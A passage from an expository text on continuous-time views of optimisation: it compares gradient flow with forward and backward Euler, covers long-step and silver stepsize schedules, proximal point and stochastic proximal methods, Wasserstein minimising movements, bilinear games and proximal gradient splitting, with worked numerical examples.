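f(x(t)) − f* ≤ e^{−2μt}(f(x(0)) − f*)

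The convergence bound for gradient flow does not depend on the largest curvature, although the number of steps gradient descent needs does. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the corresponding bound for gradient flow is ‖x(0) − x*‖²/(2t), where x* is a minimiser.

Rescaling time improves these rates without changing the path. The equation dx/dt = −1000∇f(x) traces the same curve a thousand times as fast and has the rate e^{−2000μt}. With dx/dt = −t∇f(x), the bound for convex losses becomes proportional to 1/t² instead of 1/t. Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*, show that this gain disappears when the flow is discretised. If the flow runs r times as fast on a quadratic whose curvatures lie between μ and L, forward Euler needs steps of at most 2/(rL). After k steps it has covered a time of at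 most 2k/(rL), which corresponds to 2k/L in the original flow. The loss bound at that time is e^{−4(μ/L)k}, whatever the value of r.

Speeding up the flow unevenly fails for the same reason. If t = τ^p with p > 1, the rate in the new time τ is e^{−2μτ^p}, but the flow also moves pτ^{p−1} times as fast. The longest stable step is divided by that factor, so each step still covers at most 2/L of the original flow time.

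Ushiyama and colleagues extend the argument to other equations and to every scheme with a bounded region of absolute stability, the set of values ηλ for which the iterates stay bounded. For forward Euler on gradient flow, this region is the interval from 0 to 2. They propose rescaling time in each equation so that the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equation tends to 1 in magnitude before comparing them. Gradient flow then has the rate e^{−2(μ/L)t}, or e^{−2t/κ}, which depends on the condition number κ as the rate of gradient descent does.

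Some differences between equations remain after the correction. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, has a second-order differential equation as its continuous limit. Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2022), in *Essential convergence rate of ordinary differential equations appearing in optimization*, find that rescaling time in this equation can give a rate of 1/t^p for any p, but that for p > 2 the stable steps shrink and the loss after k steps still falls only like 1/k². This is faster than the 1/k rate obtained from gradient flow. Both papers assume that each individual step stays within the stability limit.

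### Steps beyond the threshold

Gradient descent can converge even when some steps exceed the stable limit. On ½(20x² + y²), where the limit is 0.1, a step of 0.05 moves (1, 1) to (0, 0.95), and a step of 1 then moves it to the minimum at (0, 0). In the opposite order, the first step moves (1, 1) to (−19, 0), where the loss is 3,610, and the second reaches the minimum.

On a quadratic, n steps multiply the error by the product of the factors 1 − η_iλ, and only this product has to be small. *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) describes how David Young found the best steps in 1953. They are the reciprocals of the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, the polynomial that stays smallest over the range of curvatures from μ to L. For n = 2 and curvatures between 1 and 20, the steps are 0.058 and 0.264, and together they multiply the error by at most 0.693. For two steps of the best constant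 size, the bound is 0.819. For large n, the number of steps needed grows like √κ instead of κ.

On convex losses that are not quadratic, Young's steps can diverge, because the curvature may change before the long step. For 65 years after his result, no one proved that any step schedule beats a constant step on such losses. Altschuler gave the first proof in his 2018 master's thesis, with an optimal two-step schedule. For curvatures between 1 and 20, the steps are 0.070 and 0.149, and together they guarantee a contraction factor of 0.791.

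Altschuler and Parrilo call the idea hedging. A short step makes little progress on a flat loss, and a long step overshoots on a steep one, but a convex loss cannot be the worst case for both steps. In the two-step schedule, a loss with curvature 20 everywhere takes x from 1 to −0.40 and then to 0.79, while a loss with curvature 1 everywhere takes it from 1 to 0.93 and then also to 0.79. To do worse, a loss would have to be flat during the short step and steep during the long one. In one dimension convexity rules that out, because the gradient cannot grow as x moves down towards the minimum.

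The order of the steps matters. On a loss with curvature 20 for positive x and 1 for negative x, taking the long step first moves x from 1 to −1.98. The short step then brings it back only to −1.84, because the curvature is low there, and x ends up farther from the minimum than it started. Taking the short step first moves x from 1 to −0.40, and the long step then brings it to −0.34.

### Long-step schedules and their rates

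In 2023 two lines of work extended these schedules to many steps. Both study convex losses whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, and give step sizes in units of 1/L, so any step above 2 exceeds the stable limit. Grimmer (2023), in *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, used a computer to search for proofs that a pattern of steps lowers the loss by the end of the pattern, even if the loss rises partway through. Alternating steps of 2.9 and 1.5 gives a bound of about LD²/(2.2T) after T steps, where D is the largest distance to the minimiser from any point whose loss is at most the starting loss. A pattern of 127 steps, the longest being 370, gives LD²/(5.83T).

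These bounds beat the textbook guarantee of LD²/(2T) for constant steps of 1, but that is a weak baseline. The sharp bound for those steps is LD²/(4T + 2), and schedules whose steps stay below 2 come close to LD²/(8T). The more important finding was that the constant in the denominator rose by about 0.6 each time the pattern doubled in length. Grimmer conjectured that it can keep growing like the logarithm of the length, which would probably give a rate of 1/(T log T). *Stronger Lower Bounds for (Non-)Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2026) notes that no schedule with all steps below 2 can improve on 1/T by more than a constant factor.

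A larger improvement, in the exponent of T, followed within months. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, proved a rate of 1/T^{1.056} for the best iterate so far. At the same time, Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, introduced the silver schedule for strongly convex losses, and Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*, gave a simpler version for all convex ones. Its steps are

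√2, 2, √2, 3.41, √2, 2, √2, 6.83, √2, 2, √2, 3.41, …

Step t has size 1 + ρ^{ν−1}, where ρ = 1 + √2 is the silver ratio and ν is the number of times that 2 divides t. Repeating the schedule with a new, longer step between the two copies roughly doubles its length. Each step size occurs half as often as the next smaller one, and the ratio of the larger to the smaller approaches 2.41 as the steps grow.

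The table compares the proved rates without constant factors. For strongly convex losses, the number of steps also includes a factor of ln(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy.

| Method | Loss gap after n steps, convex | Steps needed, strongly convex | The same for κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 1/n | κ | 10,000 |
| Grimmer and colleagues | 1/n^{1.056} | κ^{0.947} | 6,100 |
| Silver schedule | 1/n^{1.27} | κ^{0.786} | 1,400 |
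| Nesterov's momentum | 1/n² | κ^{0.5} | 100 |

Jeong and Hong (2026), in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, proved that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on the silver rates by more than a constant factor, even with negative steps, as Altschuler and Parrilo had conjectured. Their proof limits how often long steps can occur. If a schedule of n steps brings every loss of condition number κ closer to its minimum, then for any A up to κ, at most a constant times n·A^{−0.786} of the steps can have length A or more. The silver schedule uses long steps about as often as this limit permits.

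The guarantee for convex losses holds at n = 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and a run that stops just after a long step can have a high loss. For schedules that must work at every stopping time, the best known rate is 1/n^{1.119}, and Jung and colleagues prove that no such schedule can beat 1/n^{1.184}. All these results assume convexity and exact gradients. Cyclical schedules with occasional long steps have been used to train neural networks, but the theorems do not explain why they help there.

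Flow time gives one way to interpret the silver rate. The first 1,023 steps add up to 6,725/L, more than three times what the same number of stable steps could cover. The proved bound on the loss gap after these steps is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ L‖x_0 − x*‖², almost exactly the flow's bound, ‖x_0 − x*‖²/(2t), at t = 6,725/L. The schedule therefore has about the same worst-case guarantee as the flow for the same flow time, with far fewer gradient evaluations than stable steps would need.

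Yet studying the flow would not have led anyone to the schedule, because the iterates do not follow the flow. At a step of 3.41/L, gradient descent multiplies the steepest component by −2.41, while the flow multiplies it by 0.03. A schedule and its reversal also cover the same flow time, but in the two-step example one converges on every loss in the class and the other can move away from the minimum. The descent lemma would not have led to the schedule either, because it applies to one step at a time, and choosing the best step each time gives a constant step size. Altschuler and Parrilo's proof instead combines inequalities between the gradients at all the iterates, including ones many steps apart.

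## Backward Euler and the proximal point method

Gradient descent must keep its steps short, or mix long and short steps in a careful order. Backward Euler, which uses the slope at the next point, does not have this limit:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_{k+1})

On a convex loss this scheme is stable at every step size.

### The equivalence

To prove that a backward Euler step is also a proximal step, take the loss and add the penalty for moving away from x_k:

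g(x) = f(x) + ‖x − x_k‖²/(2η)

The proximal step from x_k moves to the minimiser of g(x) = f(x) + ‖x − x_k‖²/(2η). The gradient of g is ∇f(x) + (x − x_k)/η, which is zero exactly when x = x_k − η∇f(x). This is the backward Euler equation, so its solutions are the stationary points of g. If f is convex, the quadratic penalty gives g a curvature of at least 1/η in every direction, so its only stationary point is its minimiser. Backward Euler and the proximal step then give the same point. Repeating this step is the proximal point method, which *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) traces to work by Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976.

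A gradient descent step minimises the same expression with the tangent approximation f(x_k) + ∇f(x_k)·(x − x_k) in place of f(x). *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (Wibisono and Wilson, 2015) calls gradient descent the "backward-Euler" discretisation of gradient flow, but the standard name is forward Euler.

### Losses that are not convex

If f is not convex, a solution of the backward Euler equation need not minimise g. For f(x) = −½x², the solution is x_k/(1 − η), which minimises g when η is below 1. When η is above 1, this point lies on the opposite side of f's maximum from x_k, and g has no minimum because the loss falls faster than the penalty rises.

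For the double well ⅜x⁴ − ¾x², a solver can converge to the wrong solution. With η = 2 and x_k = 0.1, the equation has three solutions, −0.79, −0.05 and 0.84. The proximal step goes to 0.84, in the same well as the flow from 0.1. Newton's method, from its usual starting point x_k, converges to −0.05, which is a local maximum of g and lies on the other side of the double well's central peak at x = 0.

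A short enough step removes the ambiguity if the loss is weakly convex. A function f is ρ-weakly convex if f(x) + ½ρ‖x‖² is convex. For a loss with continuous second derivatives, this means that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −ρ. Drusvyatskiy (2017) explains in *The proximal point method revisited* that if η < 1/ρ, then g is convex with curvature at least 1/η − ρ, so the backward Euler equation has exactly one solution, the proximal step. The lowest curvature of the double well is −1.5, so this holds for every step below ⅔. *On proximal point-type algorithms for weakly convex functions* also studies when the two methods coincide and looks for the best value of η.

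Some losses are not weakly convex for any ρ. One example is −‖x‖, which has a downward kink. Another is the chain network ½(abc − 1)², whose curvature has no lower bound, so no single step size makes g convex everywhere. The chain network still has a proximal step because its loss is never negative, but that step may not be unique.

Negative curvature makes the proximal step push points apart, even when the step is unique. On −½x² with η = ½, for example, the proximal map doubles the distance between any two points. The description in *Proximal Flow Inspired Multi-Step Methods* (2025) of the proximal map of a weakly convex function as contractive for small enough steps is therefore too strong. According to *Forward-Backward algorithms for weakly convex problems* (2023), the map is locally Lipschitz and its fixed points are the critical points of the loss.

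### Stability at every step size

On f(x) = ½λx² with λ > 0, backward Euler gives x_{k+1} = x_k − ηλx_{k+1}, and solving for x_{k+1} gives

x_{k+1} = x_k/(1 + ηλ)

The amplification factor 1/(1 + ηλ) lies between 0 and 1 for every positive η, so the iterates shrink at every step and never overshoot the minimum. The table compares the two schemes on ½(20x² + y²), started at (1, 1), at two step sizes above gradient descent's stability limit of 0.1.

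| Scheme | Step size η | Factor along x | Factor along y | (x, y) after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.11 | −1.2 | 0.89 | (6.2, 0.31) |
| Backward Euler | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.90 | (0.000009, 0.35) |
| Forward Euler | 1 | −19 | 0 | (6 × 10¹², 0) |
| Backward Euler | 1 | 0.048 | 0.5 | (6 × 10⁻¹⁴, 0.001) |

With η = 1, backward Euler shrinks y a thousandfold in ten steps, while gradient descent with its best constant step needs 70. If the curvature along x were 20,000, backward Euler would still need ten steps and gradient descent about 69,000. But backward Euler is no more accurate than gradient descent. The leading term of its local error has the same size as gradient descent's, with the opposite sign. At η = 1, each backward Euler step multiplies y by 0.5, while the flow multiplies it by 0.37 over the same time.

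The stability carries over to losses that are not quadratic. Suppose that f has curvature at least μ ≥ 0 everywhere, and let p and q be the points that the proximal step reaches from u and v. Then u − v = p − q + η(∇f(p) − ∇f(q)). Taking the dot product with p − q gives (u − v)·(p − q) ≥ (1 + ημ)‖p − q‖², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖/(1 + ημ)

*IRON* (Leplat and Hildebrand, 2026) uses this contraction as the main stability mechanism of its method. The contraction does not depend on an upper bound on the curvature. On f(x) = ¼x⁴ with η = 0.1, starting from x = 10, gradient descent moves to −90 and diverges, whereas backward Euler moves to 3.93 and then to 2.45.

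Gradient descent offers another explanation of this stability. The Moreau envelope f_η(z) is the smallest value of f(x) + ‖x − z‖²/(2η) over all x. If p is the minimiser, the envelope has gradient (z − p)/η, because a small change in p does not affect the minimum to first order. The proximal step is therefore a gradient descent step of size η on the envelope. If f is quadratic, then in any direction where f has curvature λ, the envelope has curvature λ/(1 + ηλ), which is always below 1/η and so never reaches the stability threshold 2/η. Drusvyatskiy also points out that the length of a proximal step, divided by η, is the size of the envelope's gradient, so users can check it to decide when to stop.

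### How much each step lowers the loss

The point x_{k+1} minimises g, so g is no larger there than at x_k. Written out, this is

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖²/(2η)

Every step that changes x lowers the loss, for any step size and even if f is not convex. The descent lemma gave gradient descent a similar guarantee only for η < 2/L. If f is convex, its graph lies on or above its tangent at x_{k+1}, so the guaranteed decrease doubles to ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖²/η.

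Along the flow, the loss falls by the integral of the squared speed over time. The matching quantity for one step is ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖²/η, the squared average velocity multiplied by the time η. On a quadratic with curvature λ, the loss falls by 1 + ½ηλ times this amount under backward Euler and by 1 − ½ηλ times this amount under forward Euler, so neither scheme preserves the equality exactly. For example, a backward Euler step of size 1 on ½y² takes y from 1 to ½ and lowers the loss by 0.375, while the squared average velocity times η is 0.25.

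Jüngel, Stefanelli and Trussardi (2019), in *Two Structure-Preserving Time Discretizations for Gradient Flows*, analyse two variants of backward Euler that satisfy an exact energy equality. One of them, the Gonzalez scheme, adds a correction along the direction of the step so that the drop in loss equals ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖²/η. On a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ½ηλ)/(1 + ½ηλ). This is stable at every step size, but at η = 1 and λ = 20 the factor is −0.82, so the steep component flips sign and shrinks slowly. Backward Euler multiplies it by 0.048, so the exact balance is a disadvantage here for minimising the loss.

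For a convex loss with a minimiser x*, the tangent inequality also gives a rate. Applied at x_{k+1}, it implies

2η(f(x_{k+1}) − f*) ≤ ‖x_k − x*‖² − ‖x_{k+1} − x*‖²

Adding this up over k steps, and using the fact that the loss never rises, gives f(x_k) − f* ≤ ‖x_0 − x*‖²/(2ηk). This is the flow's bound at time t = ηk, with no condition on η. If the step size varies, the sum of the steps replaces ηk, so the bound still tends to zero when the steps shrink, as long as their sum is infinite. *Almost Supermartingale Extensions of Olivier's Theorem* (2026) notes that earlier proximal theory required the sum of squared steps to be infinite, and studies a version with random errors in each proximal step.

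### A loss with a kink

The loss f(x) = |x| has no derivative at 0, but it has subgradients there. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never goes above it. At 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. The flow from x = 1 moves left at speed 1, reaches 0 at time 1 and stays there. *Continuous dynamics related to monotone inclusions and non-smooth optimization problems* (Csetnek, 2020) describes the subgradient method as forward Euler on such a flow and the proximal point method as backward Euler. With η = 0.3, the two methods give the following iterates.

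| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (subgradient) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Backward (proximal) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subgradient method always moves by 0.3, because the slope of |x| does not shrink near the minimum. It ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.2, and only shorter steps would bring it closer to 0. The fourth backward Euler step solves x = 0.1 − 0.3s, where s is a subgradient at x, which gives x = 0 and s = ⅓. In this example backward Euler matches the flow exactly at every step.

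### The cost of a step

A proximal step is itself an optimisation problem. On a quadratic, it requires solving a linear system with the matrix I + ηH, the same size as the system that gives the minimum directly. As η grows, the factor 1/(1 + ηλ) goes to zero and a single step approaches the minimum, but the penalty also becomes negligible, so the step amounts to solving the original problem. *A Unified Convergence Analysis of First Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2021) describes the same trade-off for convex losses in general, where larger steps converge faster but are harder to compute.

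The penalty makes each subproblem easier than the original. If the curvatures of f lie between μ and L, those of g lie between μ + 1/η and L + 1/η. For ½(20x² + y²) and η = 1, the condition number falls from 20 to 10.5, but the extra loop still increases the total number of gradient evaluations. Gradient descent on the subproblem takes about 12 steps to reduce its error tenfold, so ten proximal steps need about 120 gradient evaluations, compared with 70 for gradient descent on the original loss.

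Drusvyatskiy writes that, for this reason, people long regarded the proximal point method as a conceptual algorithm that guides the design of others. His survey describes methods that solve the subproblems only approximately and still gain an advantage. Catalyst, by Lin, Mairal and Harchaoui, adds momentum to the sequence of proximal steps and can use any linearly convergent method on each subproblem. If that method is gradient descent and η is near 1/L, Catalyst needs on the order of √κ gradients for a strongly convex loss instead of κ, up to logarithmic factors. Davis and Grimmer's method handles weakly convex losses with kinks. It runs a growing number of stochastic subgradient steps on each subproblem and moves to their average. It needs on the order of 1/ε² subgradients, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the squared norm of the Moreau envelope's gradient below ε, which matches the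 guarantee for stochastic gradient methods on smooth non-convex losses.

An inexact method needs a test for when a subproblem is solved well enough. Let x be an approximate solution with residual r = x + η∇f(x) − x_k, which is zero at the exact solution. Then x is the exact proximal step from x_k + r, so by the contraction inequality it lies within ‖r‖/(1 + ημ) of the proximal step from x_k. Leplat and Hildebrand use the residual in this way to decide when to stop. They solve each subproblem with a Newton method whose linear systems have the matrix I + η∇²f(x), the same form as in the Levenberg–Marquardt method for least squares.

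### Proximal steps on sampled data

In machine learning the loss is usually an average over many training examples, and stochastic gradient descent uses the gradient on a random batch of them. The stochastic proximal point method instead takes a proximal step on the batch's loss. For example, suppose two training examples have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², and each step uses one of them at random. The average loss is smallest at x = 0. Stochastic gradient descent moves from x to (1 − η)x ± η, and the proximal method moves to (x ± η)/(1 + η). Both end up scattered around 0, with a variance of η/(2 − η) for stochastic gradient descent and η/(2 + η) for the proximal method.

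| Step size η | Variance, stochastic gradient descent | Variance, stochastic proximal point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.49 |
| 100 | diverges | 0.98 |

At small steps the two methods are nearly the same. At large steps the proximal method stays bounded but does not settle at 0, because a very long proximal step goes almost all the way to the minimum of whichever example was drawn.

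Schaipp, Gower and Taylor (2026), in *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization*, turn this observation into a general theorem. For convex losses, they bound the average gap to the minimum after T steps of size η by

D²/(2ηT) + the average of E[δ_t]

where D is the starting distance to the minimiser and δ_t, the "stability index", measures how much a long step can hurt. For stochastic gradient descent, δ_t equals ½η‖g_t‖², where g_t is the batch gradient, so it grows in proportion to η. For the stochastic proximal point method, δ_t is at most the smaller of ½η‖g_t‖² and the amount by which the current loss on the batch exceeds its lowest possible value. The second quantity does not depend on η. If one setting of the parameters minimises every batch loss at once, it also goes to zero as the method approaches that point. In the two-example problem no such setting exists.

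Schaipp and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression with 50 data points, 10 parameters and batches of 5, where the proximal step has a closed form. When the model could fit the data exactly, the proximal method gave good results for step sizes up to about 100, whereas stochastic gradient descent began to fail near 0.03. Adding noise to the targets reduced the proximal method's advantage, as the theory predicts, and increasing the batch size to 25 restored it.

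Schaipp and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on the CIFAR-10 image data set, but left out the proximal method. Its update has no closed form in general, although they cite 2024 work by Milzarek and others that solves the subproblems at competitive speed for generalised linear models. They instead ran similar methods that need less computation, including the stochastic Polyak step. This minimises the tangent approximation plus the usual penalty, but does not let the approximation fall below a known lower bound on the loss, such as zero. It worked well for steps up to about 10, while stochastic gradient descent deteriorated from about 1. The experiment is good evidence that these approximations tolerate longer steps in a neural network, but it does not test full proximal steps.

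Theory for the stochastic proximal method has also become more precise. *Revisiting Stochastic Proximal Point Methods* (2025) proves convergence under a generalised smoothness condition and, separately, when the sampled losses are similar to one another. Vaidyan, Friedlander and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Convergence Rate of the Last Iterate of Stochastic Proximal Algorithms*, study the last iterate, which people normally use, whereas most earlier theorems describe the average over the run. They show that when the sampled losses are convex and Lipschitz, the expected loss after T steps is within a constant multiple of ln(T)/√T of the minimum, which is the best possible rate apart from the logarithm. Bertsekas had proved in 2011 that the last iterate converges, but gave no rate.

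Whether longer steps reduce the noise depends on where the noise enters. Leplat and Hildebrand apply backward Euler to an accelerated flow with random forcing. The noise shifts the starting point of a proximal step on the full loss, and the step then contracts that shift. For strongly convex losses, their bound on the long-run mean squared error falls like 1/α, where α is the scheme's step size, and a logistic regression experiment closely matched this rate. Their theorem does not cover noise from sampling batches, and in the two-example problem, which has that kind of noise, the variance increases with the step size.

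### Steps that need only a distance

Forward Euler adds a multiple of the gradient to a point, so it needs a space in which addition and gradients make sense. The proximal step needs only a function to minimise and a way to measure distance. If d is any distance, one can define

x_{k+1} = a minimiser of f(x) + d(x, x_k)²/(2η)

and then let η shrink to zero. If the steps converge to a curve, that curve is a natural candidate for the gradient flow. *A Kernel-Density-Estimator Minimizing Movement Scheme for Diffusion Equations* (2023) credits this idea, called minimising movements, to Ennio De Giorgi in the early 1990s, and the general theory in metric spaces to Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré.

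To recognise the limit as a gradient flow without gradients, one can use a form of the energy identity that involves only lengths:

f(x(t)) + ½∫‖x′‖² + ½∫‖∇f‖² = f(x(s)), with both integrals running from s to t

In ordinary space this equation holds only for gradient flow. By the chain rule, its two sides differ by ½∫‖x′ + ∇f‖², which is zero only if x′ = −∇f throughout. Other curves can satisfy the simpler identity, in which the loss falls by ∫‖x′‖². Jüngel and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x + y, where the path (−t, 0) satisfies it although the flow from the origin is (−t, −t). In a metric space, the speed of the curve replaces ‖x′‖ and the steepest rate of descent of f replaces ‖∇f‖, and a curve that satisfies the equation is called a curve of maximal slope. *Beginner's guide to Aggregation-Diffusion Equations* (2023) recommends this notion of solution for limits of minimising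 movements.

The main application is to probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one into the other. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed in 1998 that minimising movements with this distance produce the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes particles that drift and diffuse. *A variational finite volume scheme for Wasserstein gradient flows* (2019) describes their scheme, now called the JKO scheme, as a generalisation of backward Euler, and *Dynamical Persistent Homology via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2024) writes its step as

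ρ_{k+1} = a minimiser of J(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρ_k)²/(2η)

where J is the function to be minimised over distributions ρ. Lee (2014), in *On the Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto scheme*, lists the heat equation and the porous medium equation among the other examples, and proves that the scheme converges uniformly in space for a family of linear equations.

The heat equation on a line allows an explicit calculation. Its J is ∫ρ ln ρ, the negative of the entropy. Start from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_k. Among all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation σ, the normal one has both the smallest J and the smallest distance from the start, so the step stays within normal distributions. It keeps the mean fixed and minimises −ln σ + (σ − σ_k)²/(2η), apart from a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

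σ_{k+1} = σ_k + η/σ_{k+1}

This is backward Euler on dσ/dt = 1/σ, whose solution σ² = σ_0² + 2t gives the same spreading as the heat equation. From σ_0 = 1, one step of η = 0.1 gives a variance of 1.192, compared with the exact 1.2. The scheme also works when the distribution starts as a single point (σ_0 = 0), where it gives σ = √η, while forward Euler would divide by zero.

### A game in which the flow goes in circles

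The two Euler schemes also apply to equations that are not gradient flows. In the game min over x, max over y of xy, one player changes x to lower the product and the other changes y to raise it. Neither player can gain by moving alone from (0, 0), which is the solution, or saddle point. If both follow their own gradients, the equations are

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

The squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the flow circles the solution forever. A forward step goes along the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it, as *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) notes. It takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx) and multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). Forward Euler therefore spirals outwards at every step size, however small. Backward Euler gives

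x_{k+1} = (x_k − ηy_k)/(1 + η²), y_{k+1} = (y_k + ηx_k)/(1 + η²)

and multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + η²), so it spirals inwards. The convergence comes entirely from the discretisation error, since an exact solution of the equations would never get any closer.

Mokhtari and colleagues study the same question for bilinear games xᵀBy, where B is a square, invertible matrix. These games are a simple model of problems such as generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and another tries to tell it from real data. The proximal step for a game adds the penalty ‖x − x_k‖²/(2η) for the minimising player and subtracts the corresponding penalty for the maximising player. The method converges on bilinear games for every η, but each step requires solving an equation in both players' variables.

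The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, approximates this step with two gradient evaluations. It takes a trial step, then steps from the original point using the gradients at the trial point. The method can be derived by solving the backward Euler equation through repeated substitution. Substituting the current point into the right-hand side gives forward Euler, and substituting the forward Euler point gives extragradient. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that for a smooth game the extragradient step differs from the proximal step by less than order η². On the xy game, extragradient multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 − η² + η⁴) at each step.

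| Step size η | Forward Euler | Extragradient | Backward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.901 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2.236 | 3.606 | 0.447 |

Extragradient nearly matches backward Euler for short steps but loses its advantage at η = 1, where repeated substitution stops converging. It is a poor choice for an ordinary loss. On a quadratic with curvature λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ + η²λ², which is below 1 only when ηλ < 1. Extragradient therefore needs twice as many gradients per step as gradient descent and converges only for step sizes up to half as large.

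Optimistic gradient descent ascent avoids the second gradient evaluation by reusing the gradient from the previous step, moving each player by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Mokhtari and colleagues show that it too approximates the proximal step on bilinear games, with an error smaller than order η², and that both methods reach accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to κ ln(1/ε), where κ is here the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of BᵀB. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) uses the same comparison with the proximal point method for smooth games that are convex in x and concave in y. It proves that the objective at the averaged iterates of both methods converges to the value of the game at a rate of 1/k.

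## Combining forward and backward steps, linearising them, and changing coordinates

Backward Euler is stable at every step size on a convex loss, but each step requires solving an optimisation problem. Some schemes reduce the computation by taking the backward step on only part of the loss, or by replacing that step with a linear approximation. Other schemes apply Euler's method to a function of x instead of to x.

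### A forward step on one part, a backward step on the other

Suppose the loss is a sum f + g, where f is smooth and g may have kinks but has an easy proximal step. The gradient flow is

dx/dt = −∇f(x) − ∇g(x)

Evaluate the gradient of f at the current point and the gradient of g at the next one:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k) − η∇g(x_{k+1})

A gradient descent step on f gives z = x_k − η∇f(x_k). Then x_{k+1} = z − η∇g(x_{k+1}), which is a backward Euler step on g starting from z. So each iteration takes a gradient step on f and then a proximal step on g.

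This is the proximal gradient method, also known as forward–backward splitting. Scieur and colleagues identify it with the implicit-explicit schemes of numerical analysis, which treat the stiff part of an equation implicitly and the rest explicitly. On ½(20x² + y²), for example, we can put the steep term 10x² into g and leave ½y² as f. Only the curvature of f then limits the step size, so the limit rises from 0.1 to 2. A step of η = 1 takes (1, 1) to (0.048, 0). To use the method, we have to know which part is steep and be able to solve the implicit step for it.

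Most applications use the split because g has a kink. The standard example is the ℓ1 penalty, α times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which statisticians add to a loss to make many parameters exactly zero. Its proximal step treats each coordinate separately, minimising α|u| + (u − z)²/(2η) over u. For u > 0, the derivative is zero at u = z − ηα, which is positive only if z > ηα. By symmetry, the minimum is at u = z + ηα if z < −ηα. Otherwise, it is at the kink, u = 0. The step, called soft-thresholding, therefore moves z towards zero by ηα, stopping if it reaches zero.

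Take f(x, y) = ½(20(x − 1)² + (y − 0.5)²) with α = 1 and η = 0.05, starting from (0, 1). The gradient of f at this point is (−20, 0.5), so the forward step gives (1, 0.975). Soft-thresholding then subtracts 0.05 from each coordinate, giving (0.95, 0.925). The x-coordinate is already at its final value, while y keeps shrinking and becomes exactly zero at step 22, after 1.1 units of flow time. In the exact flow, y reaches zero at time ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and stays there. With the subgradient method, which applies forward Euler to both parts, y keeps jumping around between −0.025 and 0.075.

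### Why the minimiser stays put

When f and g are convex, the fixed points of the proximal gradient method are exactly the minimisers of f + g, whatever the step size η > 0. If x is a fixed point, a step from x returns x, so x = x − η∇f(x) − ηs, where s is a subgradient of g at x. Cancelling x and dividing by η gives ∇f(x) + s = 0, which is the condition for x to minimise f + g. In the example, the gradient of f at (0.95, 0) is (−1, −0.5). The forward step goes to (1, 0.025), and soft-thresholding brings it back to (0.95, 0).

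For convergence, η must be below 2/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of ∇f. If η ≤ 1/L, the loss f + g also never rises. Each step minimises the sum of the tangent approximation of f at x_k, the function g, and the penalty ‖x − x_k‖²/(2η). By the descent lemma, this sum is at least f + g everywhere and equals it at x_k, so minimising it cannot increase the loss.

Csetnek describes a second differential equation behind the method, dx/dt = P(x) − x, where P(x) is the point that one proximal gradient step reaches from x. Forward Euler with step size 1 on this equation recovers the method. The equation's right-hand side is single-valued and Lipschitz even if g has kinks, so the usual existence theorem applies, and its solutions converge to a minimiser whenever the step size η in P is below 2/L. If g is zero on a convex set and infinite outside it, the proximal step moves to the nearest point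 of the set, and the method becomes projected gradient descent.

### Splittings that need a correction

If both parts have kinks, one can take a proximal step on f and then one on g. This also approximates the flow, with a local error of order η², but it generally converges to a point that doesn't minimise f + g. Take f(x) = ½(x − 2)² and g(x) = ½x², whose sum has its minimum at 1. With η = 1, the step on f takes x to (x + 2)/2 and the step on g halves the result, so the iteration approaches a cycle between 1.333 and 0.667. For general η, the value after each pair of steps converges to 2/(2 + η), so for small η the error shrinks only in proportion to η.

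This happens because a fixed point of this iteration balances the gradient of f at the intermediate point against the gradient of g at the final one. At a fixed point of the proximal gradient method, both gradients are evaluated at the same point.

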